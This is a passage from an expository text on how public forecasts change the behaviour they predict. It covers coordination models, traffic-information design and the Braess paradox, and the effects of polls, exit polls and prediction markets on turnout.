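A newspaper with a precision of 1/8 raises the loss by a third compared with no newspaper, and the newspaper's error accounts for two thirds of the total loss. Investors are still rational to give it the weight they do, because anyone who gave it less would do worse at matching the others.

Morris and Shin found that more precise private estimates always help in this model. More precise public information always helps too if people have no private information to neglect.

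### How often the condition holds

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model supports openness. The quantity $(2r-1)(1-r)$ is at most 1/8, at $r=3/4$, so more precision does harm only if investors care more about matching one another than about the true value and the variance of the public error is more than eight times that of a private one. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on forecasting than any single investor, and cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. A public estimate also raises welfare compared with no public information once its precision exceeds $(2r-1)\beta$, which is always the case if it is as precise as the private estimates.

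Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply published alongside the comment. They pointed out that when $r$ is close to 1, a public estimate must be nearly as precise as a private one to be better than no public estimate. At $r=0.95$, for example, it needs 90 percent of the private estimate's precision.

They also gave an example in which private errors overlap. Two people with $r=1/2$ have estimates that share an error, such as a mistaken piece of conventional wisdom. A central bank has one source with the same error and another, equally precise, that is free of it. Averaging the two sources halves the variance of the bank's error. But the loss is 0.389 if the bank publishes the average and 0.347 if it publishes only the independent source, because the average contains the error already in people's own estimates.

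This result depends on how much of the common error the bank's first source contains. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume half as much, because the bank could reduce the error to that level by averaging private estimates. Under that assumption, the loss from publishing the best combination of the two sources is only 0.2.

Morris and colleagues also worried that a central bank that successfully steers beliefs will see "merely its own reflection" when it looks to markets for information. In the investors' case with equal precisions and $r=3/4$, the average price moves only 0.2 units away from the newspaper's estimate for each unit of difference between the true value and that estimate. A newspaper that used the average price to check its estimate would find close agreement even if the estimate was badly wrong.

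### When it is good for people to act alike

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, explain when public information helps and when it hurts. They compare two numbers. The first, $r$, is how strongly people's best responses follow the average action. The other, $r^*$, is how strongly they would have to follow it to make the best use of everyone's information without sharing it. In their model,

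$$r^*=1-\frac{\text{cost to the group of errors that people share}}{\text{cost to the group of errors that differ between people}},$$

with both costs measured per unit of variance. In the investors' contest, the two kinds of error are equally costly, so $r^*$ is zero while $r$ is 3/4. Investors coordinate when the group gains nothing from it.

Investment in a new industry can be the opposite. Suppose each investor's return rises with total investment, and $r$ is 0.4. Investors ignore the benefit they bring to one another, so $r^*$ is 0.8. If public and private estimates are equally precise, investors give the public one a weight of 62.5 percent, although 83 percent would be best. A more precise public estimate therefore always helps, even though it can make investment fluctuate more.

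A forecaster cannot tell these cases apart by watching people react without knowing their payoffs. Investors in a contest with $r=0.4$ would combine their information in exactly the same way as investors in the new industry, but the first group would rely too much on the public estimate and the second too little.

If people would reach the best outcome with complete information, and $r$ equals $r^*$, more information of either kind always helps. The guarantee for the lone farmer then holds for the whole group. Angeletos and Pavan give the example of producers in a competitive market who choose their output before they know demand. The producers' decisions are strategic substitutes, but a more precise public forecast still raises welfare.

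If the outcome would be bad even with complete information, both public and private information can do harm. Suppose the government will either subsidize each unit of investment by 1 or tax it by 1, with equal probability, and investors as a group bear 80 percent of the cost of a subsidy and receive 80 percent of the revenue from a tax. An investor who invests $k$ units more or less than usual pays an adjustment cost of $k^2/2$. With no information, investors change nothing. If they learn that a subsidy is coming, each invests one more unit, which brings in 1 from the subsidy but costs 0.5 in adjustment and 0.8 as a share of the cost of everyone's extra subsidies. Each is 0.3 worse off than with no information, and the loss is the same if they learn of a tax.

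### Telling every driver which road is clear

Crowded roads also have bad outcomes under complete information, because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two roads, and each morning an accident partly blocks one of them, with equal probability for each road. A trip on a road with $n$ drivers takes $10+0.4n$ minutes when the road is clear and $50+0.4n$ minutes when it is blocked.

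When 100 drivers don't know which of two roads is blocked, they split evenly. Half take 30 minutes and half take 70, an average of 50. A single driver who knew which road was clear would take it every day and save 20 minutes on average. But if an app tells everyone, all 100 take the clear road and the trip takes 50 minutes, so the information saves them no time on average. None would gain by switching to the blocked road, so the app's forecast that everyone will take the clear road is correct. The average would be lowest, at 45 minutes, if 75 drivers took the clear road and 25 took the blocked one.

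The app can also make everyone slower. Suppose the accident instead sends drivers on a detour that takes 50 minutes however many drivers use it. Without information, half of the drivers take 30 minutes and half take 50, an average of 40. If the app correctly reports that a particular road is clear with probability $q$, a share $q$ of the drivers take that road in equilibrium. The average trip then takes $50-40q(1-q)$ minutes.

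| Probability that the named road is clear | Drivers who take it | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 40 minutes |
| 75% | 75 | 42.5 minutes |
| 90% | 90 | 46.4 minutes |
| 100% | 100 | 50 minutes |

Every forecast in the table is truthful and leads to only one equilibrium division of traffic, but trips take longer with each gain in precision. Drivers who move to the clear road slow down everyone else on it, while those who take the detour don't slow anyone down.

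Public information can also shorten trips. *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (2023) considers drivers who do not know how many others will be travelling. In one of its examples, telling them the number lowers the expected total travel time from 0.625 to 0.542, a 13 percent drop. Whether the same announcement helps or hurts depends on how quickly each road slows as it fills.

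### Drivers who learn of another road

A navigation app can also tell drivers about roads they did not know. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) show in *Informational Braess' Paradox* that this can slow down the drivers who receive the information. The paradox is named after Dietrich Braess, who discovered in 1968 that adding a road to a network can lengthen everyone's trip.

One of their examples, with names and units added, has 3,250 commuters and 1,000 visitors crossing a town. They can take a bypass or drive through the central square. Two roads lead into the square, River Road and Hill Road, and two lead out, Mill Lane and Station Road. With $x$ thousand drivers on each, the times in minutes are:

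- **River Road:** $5x$
- **Hill Road:** $7.5+10x$
- **Mill Lane:** $13\tfrac13x$
- **Station Road:** $20$
- **Bypass:** $10x$

At first, commuters know only Hill Road, Mill Lane and the bypass, while visitors know only River Road, Station Road and the bypass. Then an app shows the commuters River Road.

| Route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hill Road and Mill Lane | 750 commuters | Nobody |
| River Road and Mill Lane | Nobody | 1,500 commuters |
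| River Road and Station Road | 1,000 visitors | Nobody |
| Bypass | 2,500 commuters | 1,750 commuters and 1,000 visitors |
| **Every driver's trip** | **25 minutes** | **27.5 minutes** |

The first commuter to try River Road gets across town in 15 minutes instead of 25. As more follow, River Road slows down and the visitors move to the bypass. The bypass ends up with more traffic than before, and River Road is no faster.

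Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a network is immune to the paradox if it is a chain of parts in which every route through a part includes a road that no other route through that part uses. In any other network, some combination of travel times produces the paradox. The town's network is not immune, because the route along Hill Road and Mill Lane has no road of its own. Two parallel roads are immune, but this does not contradict the accident example, because drivers there already knew both roads and learned only which one was blocked.

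Few real road networks meet the condition, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. But the theorem shows that the paradox is possible for some travel times, not that it is common. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) finds that ring-shaped networks are immune, and that every network is immune under a different measure of performance. In *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) simulate individual vehicles to study whether drivers who use apps and their own experience would ever reach the equilibrium in which the paradox appears.

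### What people do with information about congestion

In the laboratory, the effect of public information depends on how much experience people have. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a route-choice experiment that gave information about past congestion to none, some or all of the participants. Giving it to everyone made the group less efficient at first, but as people adjusted, groups with some or all participants informed did better than groups without the information. An evaluation soon after the launch of an app that reports congestion could therefore misjudge its long-run effect.

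Differences between people may also offer some protection from crowding. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, people who read the same warning still spread out over both roads, while copies of a single language model crowded onto the same road.

These experiments show how small groups react to information, but they cannot show how much time a city gains or loses from navigation apps. Measuring that would require comparing whole areas or days in which drivers have different information. In the accident example, a trial that gave the app to one driver would find a saving of 20 minutes, but that saving would disappear once everybody had the app. Geiger and colleagues did publish the same forecast to everyone in their cafeteria trial, but they measured the forecasts' errors, not the time people saved.

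### Telling only some drivers

One remedy is to inform fewer people. In the first accident example, where traffic on the blocked road also slows as it fills, drivers without the app still split evenly between the roads, and those with it take the clear road.

| Drivers with the app | Their average trip | Average trip of the others | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
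| 25 | 35 minutes | 50 minutes | 46.25 minutes |
| 50 | 40 minutes | 50 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 75 | 45 minutes | 50 minutes | 46.25 minutes |
| 100 | 50 minutes | – | 50 minutes |

Informing half of the drivers achieves the best possible average travel time, but all the savings go to that half. The others would save almost ten minutes by getting the app, so the arrangement would last only if someone kept them from getting it. Planners seldom control who has access, so *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) takes the number of travellers with access as given and studies what a traffic authority should tell them.

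### Giving drivers different advice

An app can share the benefit by giving each driver a private recommendation. Suppose that each morning it recommends the clear road to 75 drivers chosen at random and the blocked road to the other 25, without telling anyone which road is which. Each driver knows only that the recommended road has a 75 percent chance of being clear. Following the advice takes 40 minutes if the road is clear and 60 if it is blocked, for an average of 45. Ignoring it would take 55 on average. Each driver therefore does best by following the advice, and each driver's average trip is five minutes shorter than with a public announcement.

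The umpire's private cards helped the two fishing crews in the same way. Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023), in *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, study private advice to drivers choosing between two parallel roads and find that the best outcome is easier to achieve when road conditions are more uncertain. If drivers already knew which road was clear, those sent to the blocked one would not obey, so a radio report of the accident would be enough to undo the remedy. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) likewise focuses on messages to drivers' own devices, on the grounds that public information such as road signs is inefficient.

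People may not follow the advice even when, in theory, they should. In *Persuade or Price?*, Lu (2025) had people in groups of five choose repeatedly between a shared resource that lost value as more of them used it and an alternative whose value was uncertain. Two of the five should have used the shared resource when the alternative was bad, and none when it was good. Lu adapted the set-up from a theoretical model by Das, Kamenica and Mirka, whose *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* shows that well-designed information can reduce congestion.

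Participants first chose without help, and then received either private recommendations or a fixed tax on using the shared resource. They followed the recommendations 75 percent of the time. When the alternative to the resource was good, the recommendations and the tax both reduced use of the resource, from about 38 percent of participants to 26 percent. When the alternative was bad, the recommendations raised the average number of users from 1.73 to 2.49, above the ideal of two, and welfare fell.

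Lu traces the failure to what the advice revealed. Some participants learned for certain that the alternative was bad and used the shared resource, as intended. The others were advised to stay away but remained unsure, and about 27 percent of them used it anyway, apparently expecting most people to obey and leave it uncrowded. All of this disobedience added users to the shared resource. If a random quarter of the 100 drivers ignored their advice instead, the mistakes would partly cancel out and the average trip would still take only 46.25 minutes.

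The tax raised welfare in Lu's experiment, but it reduced use too far when the alternative was bad. The number of users fell from two to 1.38, further from the ideal of two than the 2.49 users under the advice. Lu instead judges the tax against a target of one user, the best fixed number when people cannot tell whether the alternative is good or bad. A tax works even if people misjudge one another, but private advice works only if they trust that others will follow it.

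### Publishing a vaguer forecast

A forecaster who must tell everyone the same thing can publish a range or a probability instead of a single figure. In the detour example, an app that knew which road was clear could name the wrong one on a random quarter of days. If it announced this policy in advance, drivers would correctly treat each message as 75 percent reliable. Trips would then average 42.5 minutes, compared with 50 if the app always named the clear road and 40 if it gave no forecast.

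A vaguer forecast does not always help. When the blocked road also slows down as it fills, the average trip takes 50 minutes whether the public message is 50, 75 or 100 percent reliable. When drivers are unsure how many others will travel, telling them the number can shorten trips.

How vague a forecast should be also depends on how carefully drivers choose. *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (2024) assumes that drivers accept any route within some margin of the fastest. If that margin is large enough, the best policy is to reveal nothing. Showing less detail can also help when the data is old. If an app's map is ten minutes out of date, drivers keep heading for a road that has already filled up. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) proposes blurring the information to prevent this.

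## What polls, election forecasts and prediction markets do to voters

Voters who read a poll may want to join the winning side, help the losing one or skip the trip to the polling station, whereas drivers who read a traffic forecast all want the emptier road. The voters' reactions can cancel out, so a poll can change what many people do without changing who wins.

### Four reactions to a poll

Suppose a poll shows one candidate well ahead. Voters can react in four ways, each with different effects on turnout and on the result.

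| Reaction | Turnout | Leader's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the likely winner | Unchanged | Higher |
| Helping the trailing side | Unchanged or higher | Lower |
| Staying home because the result looks settled | Lower | Depends on which side stays home |
| Leaving a hopeless candidate for a viable one | Unchanged | Depends on the deserters' second choices |

In Simon's election example, the bandwagon effect is voters joining the winner, and the underdog effect is voters helping the trailing side. Votes for the leader are complements for people who like to back a winner, because they gain more from voting for the leader when more people do, and substitutes for people who sympathize with the loser, because they gain less. Voters can also leave a hopeless candidate for their second choice, but only if there are at least three candidates. Votes for the second choice are complements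 too, because that candidate is worth voting for only if enough others do the same.

The usual explanation for staying home is a formula that Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) use in *Projecting Confidence*. A person votes if

$$P\times B+D>C,$$

where $P$ is the chance that their vote decides the election, $B$ is the benefit of having their candidate win, $D$ is their sense of civic duty and $C$ is the cost of voting. Interdependence enters through $P$, which depends on how everyone else votes.

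A poll should barely affect whether someone votes if they correctly calculate $P$, their chance of casting the deciding vote. Suppose a forecast gives a candidate 55 percent of the vote, with a standard error of about 4.4 points, and therefore an 87 percent chance of winning. With a million voters, $P$ is about 1 in 210,000, compared with 1 in 111,000 if the forecast is an even split. If having the right winner is worth $1,000 to a voter, the expected benefit of voting falls from 0.9 cents to 0.5 cents. If polls do greatly affect turnout, people must be misjudging $P$ or feeling less of a duty to vote when a race looks settled.

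### Elections in the laboratory

In a laboratory election, experimenters set each participant's preference by paying them according to which candidate wins. They can then tell whether someone who voted for the leader had preferred the leader all along.

Robert Forsythe and colleagues used this method in 1993 to study three-candidate races in groups of 14 voters. Four people earned most if Orange won and slightly less if Green won, four had the opposite preference, and six earned most if Blue won. If everyone voted for their favourite, Blue would win with six votes, although the other eight voters liked Blue least. Blue won much less often when the group held a poll before voting. The poll helped those eight unite behind Orange or Green, usually whichever came first on the ballot.

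Voters can therefore raise total welfare by abandoning their favourite. Suppose the eight voters value their first choice at 3, their second at 2 and Blue at 0, while the other six value Blue at 3 and the rest at 0. Total welfare is 18 if Blue wins and 20 if Orange or Green wins. The poll was a coordination device, like the newspaper's coin toss for the bulk order.

With only two candidates, nobody has a hopeless favourite to leave, and the main question is who turns out. Here theory predicts that an accurate poll can do harm. Suppose two people prefer candidate A and one prefers B. Having the right winner is worth 1, voting costs 0.42, and a coin toss settles ties. If a poll reveals the 2–1 split and both A supporters vote with probability $p$ while the B supporter votes with probability $q$, they are all indifferent between voting and staying home when

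$$\tfrac12\,(1-p^2)=0.42\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\,\bigl(1-p(1-q)\bigr)=0.42.$$

The first equation describes the B supporter, whose vote matters unless both A supporters vote. The second describes an A supporter, whose vote matters unless the other A supporter votes and the B supporter does not. The solution is $p=0.4$ and $q=0.6$. The B supporter, who is in the minority, votes more often because each A supporter hopes the other will vote. A wins only 57 percent of the time.

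Without the poll, each person would think the others equally likely to favour either candidate, and would vote with probability only 0.18. A would still win 57 or 58 percent of the time. Welfare, after subtracting the burden of voting, would be 1.35 without the poll and 0.98 with it, because the poll raises turnout but hardly changes the result.

Marina Agranov and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in an experiment published in 2018 and found nearly the opposite. Participants voted more often when they expected their own side to be ahead. Polls therefore produced more landslides for the majority and did not cause the loss of welfare that the theory predicted.

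Esteban Klor and Eyal Winter found a similar pattern in *On Public Opinion Polls and Voter Turnout*, but only in closely divided groups. In their experiment, information about the split raised turnout more on the slightly larger side, whose members overestimated their chance of casting the deciding vote. Klor and Winter also found that in elections for US governors between 1990 and 2005, the party ahead in the polls beat its predicted margin only in closely divided electorates. This fits the experiment, though polling errors could also contribute to this result.

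In a 2010 experiment by Jens Großer and Arthur Schram, polls raised overall turnout, and turnout was very high when the poll showed a tie. All of the increase came from floating voters, whose preferred candidate could change between elections. Total welfare hardly changed, but majorities gained from the polls more often than minorities did.

Participants in these two-candidate experiments had no financial reason to vote against their own side. The leading side could still do better after a poll because its supporters turned out in greater numbers, so a growing vote share for the leader does not prove that anyone switched sides.

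### When a forecast makes the race look settled

A poll usually gives each candidate's share of the vote, while many election forecasts give each candidate's chance of winning. Westwood and colleagues tested whether this difference matters, first in a survey experiment with 4,151 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary Senate race and saw a candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning, or both.

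The two formats gave very different impressions of the same race. Participants who read that the candidate would get 55 percent of the vote expected 56.5 percent on average. Those who read that the candidate had an 87 percent chance of winning expected a vote share of 64.6 percent. About 9 percent of those who saw only the chance of winning gave nearly that same number as their expected vote share. But around 93 percent of participants said they would vote, whichever format they saw. They could say this without having to vote, so the survey is better evidence about beliefs than about turnout.

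Westwood and colleagues ran a five-round voting game with 1,171 people, in which voting cost $1. Each person belonged to one of two teams, gaining $2 if their team won and losing $2 if it did not. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a randomly chosen vote share and chance of winning.

People voted less often as the chance of winning moved away from 50 percent in either direction. A 20-point move lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 40-point move lowered it by 6.9. Supporters of the leading and trailing teams reacted alike, which suggests that people abstained because the race seemed settled rather than because of a bandwagon or underdog effect.

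Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of the vote share, but people may still have responded to it. Voting fell by an estimated 0.17 points for each point in the chance of winning and by 0.13 for each point in the vote share, though the second estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Vote shares also never moved more than 10 points from an even split. A candidate with 55 percent of the vote is 5 points from even in a poll but 37 points from even in a forecast of the chance of winning.

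If a forecast lowers turnout, its effect on the result depends on who stays home. Suppose 52 percent of the electorate prefer the candidate who is ahead, and 60 percent on each side would normally vote. If turnout falls by 7 points on both sides, the leader still wins with 52 percent. If it falls only among the leader's supporters, the leader gets 49 percent and loses.

Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 by making some of her supporters less likely to vote. Websites that published the candidates' chances of winning had left-leaning audiences, and more than 30 percent of Democrats in a national survey expected one candidate to win comfortably. Across US elections since 1952, people who expected a comfortable win were about 2.5 percent less likely to vote than people who expected a close race. However, the survey does not show whether forecasts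 caused the Democrats' confidence, and people who care less about an election may also judge its closeness differently.

An earlier experiment by David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra seems to contradict these results. They told a diverse national sample either how many people supported each of three policies or how likely each policy was to pass. The poll figures affected participants' own opinions, but the probabilities did not. Low support made people less favourable to a policy, but high support did not make them more favourable.

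The two experiments measured different reactions. Rothschild and Malhotra asked people what they thought of a policy, and people may consider how many others support it when they decide. Westwood and colleagues asked people to pay for a vote, and people can use a probability of winning to judge whether the vote is worth the money. A forecast can therefore stop people from voting without changing their opinions.

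### Exit polls that arrived before the voters

A French electoral reform provided an unusually clear test of how knowing the result affects turnout. People in some French overseas territories used to vote after the media had published exit polls from the mainland, so they already knew the result, until the reform changed the timing of their vote. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015) estimate in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points.

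Morton and colleagues also found that the people who still voted were more likely to choose the expected winner. They interpret this as bandwagon voting, but a similar change could occur without anyone changing sides. Suppose 70 percent of the electorate would vote if they did not know the result, and 53 percent of those voters would choose the winner. If learning the result keeps home 4 percent of the electorate who would have backed the winner and 7 percent who would have backed the loser, turnout falls by 11 points and the winner's share rises to 56 percent.

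The same information had a smaller effect in the 2017 French elections, when many people had already voted before it leaked and others may never have seen it. Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before French polling stations closed, which French media were not allowed to do. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* first estimated that turnout fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. A later version, which added a comparison with 2022, lowered the estimate to 1.1 points and found a stronger effect near the Belgian border. It also found signs of a small underdog effect, amounting to at most one point of the winning margin.

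Exit polls can also raise turnout. Denmark's 2009 referendum on the royal succession needed a majority and yes votes from at least 40 percent of the whole electorate. An exit poll suggested that the proposal might fall short, turnout rose in the last hours, and the proposal passed. Some observers credited the exit poll. Supporters had the same incentive as members of the threshold group who learn that they almost have enough cooperators, but we cannot tell from a single referendum how many would have voted anyway.

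### Close polls in Switzerland and the United States

Swiss referendums offer better evidence, because they are frequent and many people vote by post over several weeks. In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (2024), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues studied 52 national referendums. They used daily records of postal votes in Geneva to see what happened to turnout when a poll came out.

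Turnout rose sharply right after the release of a closer poll. Bursztyn and colleagues found no difference in turnout or its trend before the release, so it is unlikely that closer referendums had attracted more interest all along. An earlier version of the study, *Polls, the Press, and Political Participation* (2017), found that close votes had higher turnout only when polls existed. Close polls also had a larger effect where newspapers reported on them more.

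The trailing side gained more from close polls than the leading side did. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that, under plausible assumptions, the effects were large enough to reverse the results of important votes. Referendums have only two options, so voters could not have been abandoning a hopeless third option. But the trailing side's higher share could have come either from sympathetic voters who changed their minds or from supporters who would otherwise have stayed home.

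Experiments in the United States gave less consistent results. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed people polls before the 2010 elections for governor, some indicating a close race and others not. People changed their beliefs in response, though they overestimated the chance of a very close result. Their turnout did not change. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between information about closeness and turnout. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on how much the information changed people's beliefs, which the researchers had to make assumptions about.

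Other field experiments did find an effect. Westwood and colleagues cite one in which hearing about a close poll raised turnout when the message came by telephone but not by postcard. In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) argue that some earlier experiments compared a message about closeness with a message about something else, so any difference in turnout could come from the wording rather than from beliefs about the race. Their own messages about closeness raised turnout.

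### Why the results disagree

The findings disagree partly because people lost different amounts of uncertainty. Voters in the French overseas territories learned who had won, so they could be certain that their votes would not matter. Participants in the experiments by Gerber and colleagues learned only that a race was closer or less close than they had thought. A belief can change by a few points without changing whether someone votes.

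Whether the trailing side can still win also matters. Supporters of the losing candidate in the French overseas territories could no longer change the result, while the trailing side in a close Swiss poll could see that a few more votes might be enough. This could explain why the winner's share rose in the French territories and the trailing side's share rose in Switzerland.

Another difference is whether the information is public. A newspaper poll reaches people who talk to one another, and campaigns may respond by spending more on a close race. A field experiment that sends polls to scattered individuals misses these indirect effects. The Swiss effects were larger in places with more newspaper coverage, which is consistent with this, but the reason could also be just that more people there saw the poll.

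Researchers could measure indirect reactions by varying the share of voters in a town who receive a forecast. Suppose 10 percent of voters receive it in some randomly chosen towns and 90 percent in others. If turnout among people who did not receive the forecast differs between the two kinds of town, those people must be reacting to their neighbours or to the campaigns. An experiment that sends the forecast to half of the voters in every town could not detect these indirect reactions.

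To separate the four mechanisms, researchers also need to know what people preferred before they saw the forecast. Vote totals are the same whether a supporter switches to another candidate or stays home while someone else turns out for that candidate. Laboratory experiments solve this by assigning preferences, but this also removes loyalty and civic duty. Outside the laboratory, researchers could ask the same people about their preferences before and after a forecast, then check official records to see whether they voted. Adding and removing a third candidate would help identify people who abandon hopeless candidates.

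Existing estimates are most useful on whether forecasts keep people from voting. Laboratory and French studies both find that people vote less when a result looks settled, though estimates of the effect range from about 1 to 11 points. Field evidence that voters switch to the expected winner is weaker, because changes in turnout can produce the same pattern. The clearest evidence on whether voters abandon hopeless candidates comes from the laboratory.

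### Prices that look like probabilities

A *prediction market* lets people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a candidate wins. If a contract costs 70 cents, people usually read the price as a 70 percent chance of winning. In a two-candidate race, such a price could discourage people from voting, just as a forecast of the chance of winning could. In a crowded primary, it could also persuade people that their favourite has no chance.

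The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first since prediction markets became a regular part of political news. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that people traded $2.7 billion on that year's elections on the two largest markets, including $1.9 billion on congressional races. Trading on the 2024 elections had reached $8.5 billion, mostly on the presidency.

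The influence on journalists is the easiest to see. Yoon (2026), in *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?*, lists Kalshi's agreements with the broadcasters CNN, CNBC and Fox, and Polymarket's with Dow Jones, publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*. Sataua (2026) reported in October, in *Most Americans oppose election betting*, that television networks were adding market prices to their midterm coverage, although 60 percent of Americans opposed betting on elections. These agreements put prices in front of people who would never visit a market, but they do not show how often a price changes what a journalist writes about a candidate.

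Lee (2026), in *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters*, describes a survey in which market odds shifted people's views of which candidates were electable. Such a shift could lead voters to abandon a candidate they think is hopeless. But experiments by Gerber and colleagues showed that a change in beliefs does not necessarily change turnout, and the same may be true of vote choice.

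There is even less evidence on donors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that voters and donors use market odds as a proxy for how a candidate is doing. Donors have reason to do this if each wants to support only a candidate who can afford to compete. Donations are then complements, and a low price could make all the donors hold back at once. Testing this would require donation records from shortly before and after a price change that had no political cause. No such test for the 2026 midterms seems to have appeared yet.

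### How far could a small bet reach?

In many midterm markets, a few traders could change the price. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research and advocacy group, analysed 7,466 markets on House and Senate races in *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*. By August, 1 percent of accounts were responsible for 68 percent of the midterm betting on Polymarket. Yoon cites research that found a $3,500 bet could move the price in 97 percent of midterm markets by at least five cents.

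The Anti-Corruption Data Collective warns in its full briefing, *Gambling on Democracy*, that small bets could influence news coverage, fundraising and perhaps voters. By a rough calculation, moving a favourite's price from 80 to 85 cents would lower turnout by about 0.9 percentage points among people who saw the price and reacted like the participants in Westwood and colleagues' voting game. If one voter in ten saw it, overall turnout would fall by less than 0.1 points. If turnout fell equally on both sides, the result would not change. One small bet is therefore unlikely to decide an election through turnout, although a price that many news outlets repeat for weeks could have a larger effect.

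Kalshi told the news agency AFP that other buyers cancel out attempts to manipulate its odds (*Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation*, Hürriyet Daily News). Traders do have a reason to bet against a price they think is wrong. But if voters or donors react to a false price by backing the candidate it favours, the price becomes a little less wrong, and the reward for correcting it shrinks. In the bandwagon example, a false forecast led to victory for a candidate who would otherwise have lost.

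Markets can also react to other forecasts. On the night of the 2018 midterms, the website FiveThirtyEight's forecast briefly gave Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House in error. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' price on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50 percent, and that yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. The forecast error came from misleading partial counts, and some traders may have misread those counts on their own. But the timing suggests that the faulty forecast moved prices within minutes.

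### Accuracy is a separate question

Most research on prediction markets is about how well they forecast. Rossbach (2026), in *When Do Prediction Markets Improve Election Forecasts?*, combined market prices with a statistical model for Senate and governor races in 2022 and 2024. Ninety days before the election, adding the prices reduced the model's average squared error by 28 percent in both years. The day before the election, adding them increased the error in 2022 and made little difference in 2024.

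Such results cannot show whether prices affect voters. A market could be accurate because traders know a great deal, or partly because people acted on its prices. It could also be wrong because its prices kept the favourite's supporters at home. Studies of accuracy usually leave out this effect. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* is an example. In its 2026 model, a person's vote depends on their political type, the state of the race and chance, but not on the market price. The model can therefore explain how an unrepresentative group of traders might forecast an election, but not how their forecast might change it.

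Confident forecasts that failed are no better evidence that forecasts affect voters. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that betting markets gave Remain about a 75 percent chance on the day of the Brexit referendum, and that forecasts gave Clinton 84 to 90 percent in October 2016. Supporters of both may have become complacent, but an event with a 25 percent chance should happen one time in four even if nobody reads the forecast.

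### Could a price tell politicians what others will do?

Nechepurenko proposes that market prices coordinate the behaviour of donors, politicians and journalists because each knows the others have seen the same number. A donor who privately doubts a candidate may keep giving as long as other donors do. If a falling price makes donors expect each other to stop, they may all stop together. On this hypothesis, prices affect elections more through these groups than through ordinary voters.

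To judge which price changes might have this effect, Nechepurenko constructs a *Signal Credibility Index*:

$$\text{SCI}=VR\times(1-TS)\times(1-HHI).$$

The variance ratio $VR$ is above one when price changes tend to continue and below one when they tend to reverse. $TS$ is one when traders buy and sell in equal amounts and zero when they all trade in the same direction. $HHI$ approaches one as a few traders hold most of the positions. For example, if $VR$ is 1.2, 85 percent of trading is buying (so $TS$ is 0.3) and $HHI$ is 0.2, the index is 0.67. The table applies the index to Donald Trump's price on Polymarket after three events in 2024.

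| Event | Immediate change | Change after four hours | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with Joe Biden | +11.1 cents | +2.0 cents | 0.15 |
| Attempt on Trump's life | +10.9 cents | +10.9 cents | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 cents | −2.0 cents | 0.22 |

The index is based entirely on trading, so it does not measure whether donors stopped giving or voters stayed home. Some of its inputs are also guesses. Nechepurenko had no figures for the concentration of positions and assumed a moderate level for all three events. He proposes that a price change affects behaviour when the index exceeds some threshold, but he does not give a value for the threshold or test the claim.

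The debate fits the hypothesis poorly. It has the lowest score, yet it set off the campaign's most visible change of course among politicians and donors, ending in Biden's withdrawal. The odds of a withdrawal on Polymarket rose from about 19 percent before the debate to about 50 percent the next day. Nechepurenko concludes that the signal attracted more attention than its quality deserved. But the index used Trump's price, and Democrats deciding whether to abandon Biden may have paid more attention to the odds of Biden's withdrawal. They had also watched the debate, and might have abandoned him without any market.

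To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to estimate how much a price change alone affects behaviour. Nechepurenko acknowledges that the size of this effect is unknown. Coordination is even harder when several markets show different prices, because a donor who follows Polymarket cannot be sure that others aren't following Kalshi.

### When the votes contradict the price

Prediction market odds can also affect how people react to an election result. Spencer Pratt lost the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, although the odds had favoured him to reach the general election. Hürriyet Daily News reports that right-wing influencers cited those odds as evidence of fraud, sometimes in posts tagged "paid partnership".

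The problem may extend beyond one city. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) describes a survey in which more than a third of likely voters said they would have less confidence in an election if its outcome differed from the market odds. If many of them meant it, even well-calibrated prices would lower public confidence in some elections, since candidates with a 90 percent chance should lose one race in ten.

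## Who should choose among forecasts that would come true

An epidemic projection can look wrong because people acted on it. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected that Britain would need far more critical care beds than it had if the government tried only to slow the spread of Covid-19. The government changed its strategy straight away, and critics later called such models too pessimistic because the outcome was milder than the projection.

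### How a model can change an epidemic

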